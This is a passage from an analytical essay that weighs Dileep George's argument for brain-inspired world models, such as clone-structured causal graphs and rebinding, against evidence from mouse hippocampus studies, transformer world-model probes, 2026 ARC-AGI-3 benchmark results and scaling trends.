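Keeping the graph and relearning the observations is called rebinding. In *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues (2023) treat the learned graph as a schema, a template with slots for new observations. They tested this approach on a game with a 4 × 4 grid of symbols that change places after every episode while the grid stays the same. The CSCG learned the grid in 9 episodes, or 900 steps. The Episodic Planning Network, a deep reinforcement learning agent, needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance, and the two then earned comparable rewards.

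That is a huge difference, but Guntupalli and colleagues gave the CSCG agent its exploration strategy and planning algorithm, while the network had to learn how to explore and plan from rewards. The CSCG agent earned 26.4 rewards per episode when it explored the grid systematically, but only 17.3 when it wandered at random. In a second game, set in city streets with a new map every time, it earned 21.7 and the network earned 28.7. The CSCG agent fell behind while exploring, but once it had a map, it took the shortest possible routes.

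Rebinding also worked in simulated 3D rooms. The agent first learned six layouts, then entered rooms with the same layouts but new colours and lighting. It found the right schema within 2,000 steps in every case, compared with about 50,000 steps to learn a room from scratch. Navigation got gradually worse as the difference in size between the new room and the old one grew.

This is evidence for robust generalization, since changing the wall colour leaves the graph intact. But the generalization depends on having already learned a suitable graph, and Guntupalli and colleagues taught the model each schema separately. An animal gets one continuous stream of experience and has to discover where one schema ends and another begins, a problem they list as future work.

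### Space as a sequence

The hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, contains place cells, neurons that fire mainly when an animal is at a particular spot. In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) propose that these cells respond to a sequence of sensations, and that experimenters see the response as a location when they plot it on a floor plan.

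Suppose a rat has learned a small square room, and one of its place cells fires in the middle. If the experimenter makes the room longer, the cell may fire in two spots, one at the old distance from the left wall and the other at the old distance from the right wall. It fires more strongly at the left spot when the rat walks rightwards, and at the right spot when the rat walks leftwards. A CSCG behaves the same way because the sequence "wall, then several steps of empty floor" now ends at the left spot when the rat walks rightwards and at the right spot when it walks leftwards. Raju and colleagues point out that a purely geometric model based on distances to walls doesn't explain the effect of direction.

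The model reproduces more than a dozen such findings, but one result doesn't fit. When two identical rooms face in opposite directions, rats' place cells no longer fire at matching spots in both rooms. The model's clones still do, unless the model also receives a compass-like signal or further training with an asymmetric connection between the rooms. The theory also makes the testable prediction that place cells should respond over larger areas on a checkerboard floor than on a randomly patterned one, because a checkerboard repeats the same contexts.

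Some of the CSCG's similarities to rats are undesirable in an engineered system. Place fields grow larger in the middle of an empty arena, which Raju and colleagues attribute to the model's difficulty in separating long, identical sequences. That difficulty also makes the model lose its way in a big empty room.

### The evidence from mice

A stronger test came from a group at the Janelia Research Campus that did not include George or his co-authors. For *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025), Sun, Winnubst and colleagues recorded thousands of hippocampal neurons in each of 11 mice while the animals learned a task over days or weeks.

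The task resembles the A-B-C and D-B-E example. Each mouse ran along one of two virtual corridors that looked identical except for a cue near the start, which showed whether water would come at a near or a far reward zone. To lick only in the right place, the mouse had to remember the cue while it ran through the grey stretches that followed.

At first, the neurons responded similarly to all the grey stretches. As the mice learned, the patterns became orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. On average, the grey stretches within a corridor separated first, then the two versions of the stretch before the far reward, and finally the two versions of the stretch before the near reward. Activity at the start and end of the corridors remained similar, which makes sense because at the start the mouse didn't yet know which trial it was on, and at the end it no longer needed to know.

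Sun and colleagues trained several models on the same sequences. Some were recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, including a long short-term memory (LSTM) network. Another was a network of spiking units that learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two units according to when each is active.

| Model | Separate states after training? | Same order of learning as the mice? |
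| --- | --- | --- |
| CSCG | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrent network whose units compete (softmax) | Yes | No |
| Spiking network with Hebbian learning | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with standard units | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM and transformer | Only if training explicitly encouraged it | Not applicable |

The order of learning makes this good evidence for the CSCG, since several quite different models reached the same final state. That order is an average, however, and individual mice varied. The comparison also leaves open how the brain would carry out expectation-maximization. Sun and colleagues note that Hebbian learning can approximate it, but their own Hebbian network separated the states in a different order.

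The mice also showed something like rebinding. When new cues replaced the old ones, three trained animals learned each new pair in about 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original. Outside the cue region, their neural activity stayed much the same. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, points out that the discoverers of place cells had already noticed that factors other than position affected the cells' firing.

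The experiment supports the CSCG as a model of the hippocampus, but it is weaker evidence about how to build AI, because an accurate model of the brain may not be the best design for a machine. The transformer and the LSTM predicted the next sensation with high accuracy without developing mouse-like states, so the task did not require those states. Sun and colleagues suggest that separate states might make planning easier, but they didn't test the models on planning.

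George's own argument also has a gap. He bases his hopes on the neocortex and its uniform design, while the mouse recordings come from the hippocampus, an older structure with a different architecture. George and colleagues suggest that other brain areas learn sequences in a similar way, but the mouse study can't confirm this.

### Rebinding as an account of in-context learning

A CSCG becomes a small language model if each token of a text is an observation and the only action is to move to the next token. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) used this model to propose an explanation of in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from its input without any change to its weights.

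Clones separate the meanings of a word, so "bank" has different states in "river bank" and "bank robber". They can also merge contexts. If "bread and butter" and "milk and honey" pass through the same clone of "and", the model will accept "bread and honey", even though that phrase was not in its training data.

Rebinding fills in the slots for a new task. For instance, a CSCG that has learned to reverse lists of the letters A to E might be given an example with unfamiliar symbols. The algorithm first measures how well the rest of the sequence predicts each token. The brackets around the list match the predictions, so their states stay fixed as anchors. Where the model predicts an A with high confidence but the sequence contains a new symbol, the algorithm attaches that symbol to the state for A. It then runs the old reversal circuit on the new list. In the same way, it can use "I wrote in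 a notebook using a dax" to attach "dax" to a state for "pen" or "pencil".

Swaminathan and colleagues tested retrieval on GINC, an artificial dataset in which sentences come from five hidden sources that share a vocabulary. With examples of 8 or 10 tokens, a CSCG with 50 clones per token predicted the most likely next token at least 95% of the time. With 10 clones, accuracy fell below 75%. They see this as a small version of how new abilities appear in larger language models.

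The claim that LLMs use the same mechanism is a hypothesis. The experiments show that schemas and rebinding are enough to produce in-context learning in a CSCG, but a transformer might do it differently. If the hypothesis is correct, it creates a problem for George's wider case, because LLMs would already have learned one of the structures he wants, reusable templates with slots, from next-token prediction alone. That would make it harder to defend Premise 5, that LLMs lack a suitable world model and that scaling won't supply one.

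### Combining clones with neural networks

George's team at DeepMind also tried to extract a map from a transformer. In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) trained one on random walks through a room of 300 places with only four different observations. It predicted the next observation almost perfectly. But it could plan a route only by generating possible walks and checking where they led, which takes exponentially more computation as the distance grows. And because so many places looked alike, it couldn't recognize its destination when it got there.

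Their remedy was a discrete bottleneck. At each step, the network had to compress its history into one of 1,000 codes before it received the next action, then use the code and the action to predict what came next. With only one-step prediction, two places with identical neighbours could share a code, so one version of the model predicted three steps ahead. After training, the researchers counted which codes followed which under each action and discarded the rare transitions. The remaining transitions formed a map that an ordinary route-finding program could use. A model trained on many rooms could also produce a map of a new room from its input alone.

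Both sides can cite this result. The plain transformer could not answer the planning question, which supports George's view that a system needs a model it can query in many ways. But a fairly small addition to a transformer fixed this without a hand-built set of clones. Dedieu and colleagues, including George, give the size of the CSCG's transition table as a reason to prefer the new method.

A CSCG with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 clones of each would have 5 million states and a full table of 25 trillion possible transitions. Most pairs of tokens never occur together and need no storage, but the table would still be very large, and 100 contexts is not many for a common word.

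A second difficulty is that a CSCG needs a fixed list of possible observations. For 3D rooms, George's team grouped the images into clusters beforehand and used the cluster numbers as the observations. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, July 2026), from a separate group, describes a way to learn the list and the map together. The method replaces expectation-maximization with gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, and connects the CSCG to a network that turns images into discrete codes. Errors in the map could then be used to improve that network.

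They tested it in four grid worlds of 16 to 87 places, each marked with a digit. Every visit showed a new handwritten image of that digit. The system found every true connection between neighbouring places, but only 16% to 44% of the connections in its transition table were real. Among the connections that the agent's most probable path used regularly, 95% to 100% were real.

So a CSCG can work as one part of a neural network, which fits the mixture of methods that George and his co-authors recommended in 2020. But the worlds were small, flat and unchanging, and the researchers still had to choose the number of clones in advance. For a room with a uniform interior, they manually gave the interior digit more clones than the rest. A model in *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* adds places to its map as the agent explores, but Nikzad and colleagues observe that it learns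 by counting, which makes it hard to train together with a neural network. They say the most immediate open problem is recruiting new clones on demand. No one has shown a CSCG working at the scale of an LLM either, so we don't yet know whether its advantages in small rooms would carry over to the variety of data that LLMs handle.

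## The case for scaling and the evidence of 2025 and 2026

After the panel on AI architectures at AI Debate 3, Jeff Clune asked the sceptics why researchers should now add structure rather than keep scaling up, a question that many defenders of scaling would still ask. He said that ChatGPT had fewer flaws than GPT-3, which had fewer than GPT-2 and GPT-1, and that "the same playbook, just scaled up" had removed those flaws, as quoted by New Savanna. George agreed that scaling would bring more impressive results, but did not agree that the flaws were fewer. He said that many algorithms improve as they grow and that the issue was "a question of the scaling efficiency."

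One can put numbers on that. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls as a power of C, the computation used in training:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the computation; with an exponent of 0.1, it would take about a thousand times. George is in effect betting that models built on cortical principles follow a better scaling curve, but the tests of the RCN and the CSCG were too small to establish one. Loss is also only a rough guide to a model's flaws, because a small drop can bring an ability that users notice at once.

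Yejin Choi, a computer scientist on the panel, disputed Clune's premise on different grounds. She said that ChatGPT was no larger than the biggest version of GPT-3 and owed its improvement to a huge amount of human feedback.

Clune gave a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 "within the current paradigm", and Marcus offered to bet against him. But Clune's paradigm included more than bigger GPTs. He wanted machines to search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments, with human data to speed up the process.

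Schmidhuber thought neural networks with world models mainly lacked cheap computation. But he conceded that a learner in the real world gets few examples and has to use them wisely, and that neural methods were "not yet there", a point that matters to George.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made the case for scaling from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he argued, researchers first built human knowledge of the problem into their programs. General methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, eventually beat these hand-built approaches. In one of his vision examples, convolutional networks displaced programs that looked for edges. This history is a bigger problem for the RCN, which has built-in contours and surfaces, than for the CSCG, which learns its map from raw sequences and assumes little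 about space. George tries to meet Sutton's objection by building in only a "handful of assumptions".

Sutton's bitter lesson supports general methods, not LLMs in particular. Transformer reports that David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company trying to build AI that learns from experience without imitating human data.

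### World models inside next-token predictors

Defenders of scaling can answer George more directly than by appealing to history. They argue that predicting data well may require a model of whatever produces it, so a network trained hard enough to predict will build one. The Othello and New York studies tested this idea on small transformers.

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT-style network on 20 million randomly generated games (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Its training data contained only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules, yet it proposed an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a probe, a small second network that uses the first one's internal activity to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7%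 of the time, compared with 26.2% on a network with random weights.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the network's activity to flip a disc on its internal board. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is good evidence that the network used its internal board to predict moves.

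The New York result is less encouraging. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes written as sequences of turns. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible. The researchers then tested pairs of routes that reached the same corner and had the same destination. Both routes in a pair should allow exactly the same continuations, but the networks often allowed different ones, and a map reconstructed from one network's output contained streets that could not exist. When the researchers forced detours at a rate of 1%, one network's success in reaching its destination fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

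A CSCG should do well on this test, since it is designed to give each place a single state of its own. But some of the trouble came from the training data. A transformer trained on random walks through the city coped with detours far better than one trained on the shortest routes, although its map was still imperfect. Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so a model trained on them gains little from representing what happens after one. Li and colleagues' best network also learned from random games, and George's agents wandered at random.

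These were small networks in closed worlds, and neither study settles what a frontier LLM does in a world it hasn't met.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, bears more directly on that question. An agent must explore, build a model of each environment, work out the goal and plan (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). These requirements overlap heavily with the tests of model-building, data efficiency and strong generalization that George and colleagues accepted in 2020.

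The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. The designers excluded words, numbers and cultural symbols and relied only on what they call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals. Companies can see only 25 of the 135 environments.

The score rewards learning from little experience. If people typically need h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, its score for the level is

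(h / a)²

with a cap just above the human standard. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes five times as many gets 4% and has to stop. Later levels count for more. In the foundation's example of an environment with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total, so an agent that finished every first level at human speed and nothing else would score 6.7%.

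When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Models were failing at the tutorial.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from these two later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. The analysts called the most common failure a "true local effect, false world model". In one game, Opus 4.7 noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted actions on the wrong rules. Both failures illustrate George's complaint well.

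It went out of date within months.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | See below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The November scores on the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, apparently with adapted setups, so OpenAI isn't the only company with scores this high.

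ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the September model's actions with those of people. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison favours people because the median excludes players who failed the level, and failure was common. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 participants, all 10 players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 12 finished another. The organisers relaxed the human standard in April from the second-best player to the median, but that raised scores by only about half a point.

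How Astra played the games is just as relevant to George's case. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what each control changed and which moves had to come next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added modules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it saw. This is close to what Kansky and colleagues designed the schema network to do in Breakout, except that nobody labelled the objects for Astra or gave it a planning algorithm.

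Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He has a point about their usefulness. But an LLM built them, which is hard to reconcile with premise 5 of George's case, that LLMs lack a suitable world model and that scaling won't supply one. That leaves the premise as a narrower claim about where LLMs can build such models and how reliable the models are. Marcus calls robustness the key unknown.

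In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for GPT-5.6 Sol, which then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. The adapted setup seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, but ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should not need it.

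A more serious worry is that an agent may have practised on similar games in training, which the action count leaves out because it starts when the agent meets an environment. As a warning, the foundation's paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of the colours in the earlier ARC puzzles, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still invent thousands of similar games and train a model on them.

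The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were less cautious in September, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

### The data used in initial training

Astra needed little experience of each new game, but it had already been trained on an enormous amount of data. Leading American companies rarely publish how much data they use for this initial training, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it used about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so Qwen3 had a few hundred thousand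 times as much language as a child.

That ratio overstates the difference in learning ability. The child also sees, touches and acts for 13 years, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution, while Qwen3 covers more languages and subjects than any child. A better comparison would use the same task for both. Transformer gives the example of driving. A Florida teenager must log 50 supervised hours before taking the test, while Waymo's system has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, the teenager covers 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's total. However, Waymo's system isn't an LLM, and the teenager already has years of experience with roads and moving objects before the first lesson.

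Adam Marblestone suggested to the magazine that people may be better only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world", not at learning in general. That fits George's view that people learn quickly because they have suitable assumptions. If an LLM acquires such assumptions in its initial training, it needs the huge data set only once, and all the tasks that follow benefit.

George can still object to how much data scaled models need. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, says in Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026) that data efficiency and continual learning are among the big remaining gaps. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from new experience without forgetting. Astra keeps what it learns about a game in its notes and reasoning, and its weights don't change.

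Astra also cost more than human players. Its best run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. These figures support Astera's complaint about energy, though most of Astra's bill reflects market pricing rather than electricity.

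### Consistency on easy questions

Robustness is harder to judge from a game score, because a model can do very well on average and still fail at random. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly on every repeated try and every close variant.

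The fall may be less serious than it looks. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try and its errors are independent, its chance of five correct answers in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Occasional slips spread over many questions could therefore produce a drop of this size without any special weakness to changes in wording. The slips still matter to people who rely on the model, whatever their cause.

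George should find the kind of error more interesting. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. George thinks reasoning has to be part of perception, so he would predict that a model could reason at length about a picture it had misread. In Scienceline, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a similar case, in which an AI system struggled with a stop sign shown on a billboard because its training had included nothing like it.

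But the questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so the 73% figure doesn't measure the share of vision errors in ordinary use. The results also don't show that an RCN would do better. No one has tested an RCN on questions about varied photographs, and the LLMs answered most of the questions correctly.

### How much of the progress came from scale

The gains of 2026 weaken George's case only if they came from the approach he criticises. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. In *A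 Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) had estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old result with 1/36 of the original computation.

Taken literally, this supports George's case, because it means that scaling alone did not produce most of the recent progress. Choi made the same point about ChatGPT in 2022. On ARC-AGI-3, a change in how the model kept its reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, with no change in its size.

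The evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives much less support to George's positive proposal for brain-inspired world models. The improvements were to LLMs and the way companies train and run them, and none of the published accounts attributes them to a model of the cortex. In the debate, George said the issue was scaling efficiency, and his opponents have since improved it quickly without changing paradigm.

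Model size still seems to matter. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 and the larger Sonnet 5.5, from nine days earlier, at 72.44%. Differences in setup or training could explain part of that gap. Kaplan also calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

However, Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. Its developers built it for the contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's. But it shows that learning these games doesn't require a frontier company's servers, and Faisal attributes the contest's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting systems during the test. George needs more evidence of this kind, ideally from one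 of his own models.

### An LLM that designs its successor

A commenter on Steven Byrnes's post about George described a possibility that would make the choice of paradigm less important. Companies might scale LLMs to about 10²⁹ operations and get a system that is clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, yet good enough to develop a better architecture within another year or two. The commenter granted that LLMs may not be the right kind of algorithm, but could find no argument that ruled this out. Such a system could make up for its poor learning by repeatedly training new versions of itself on the tasks it encountered, which would be wasteful compared with a better algorithm but perhaps affordable.

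The commenter's main claim was that nobody could show in advance that LLMs would fall short of AGI, though they might well do so. Byrnes did not try to refute this and said his post was about the scenario in which people invent a different kind of algorithm first.

The figure of 10²⁹ is a thousand times the 10²⁶ that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most of 2026's Claude models, so most of that experiment has yet to be run. Marblestone told Transformer that scaling doesn't have to solve continual learning automatically, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". He doubts the timing because he believes LLMs will struggle to leave the current paradigm. Yuan Cao, who co-founded Unreasonable Labs, is more skeptical and thinks LLMs alone can't produce truly new ideas. He compares an LLM to a net that more data can make denser but never free of holes.

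Recent results in mathematics count against Cao. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. AGI Society also describes a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an unreleased model generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it, but the solution was still open to independent scrutiny in September.

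A new learning algorithm is harder to specify and check than a mathematical proof. A mathematician can state the conjecture in advance, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Researchers have no agreed specification for a successor to the LLM, and a design that works in a small test environment may fail at scale, as George's own models might. An LLM that proposed a successor would still have to train it to find out whether it worked.
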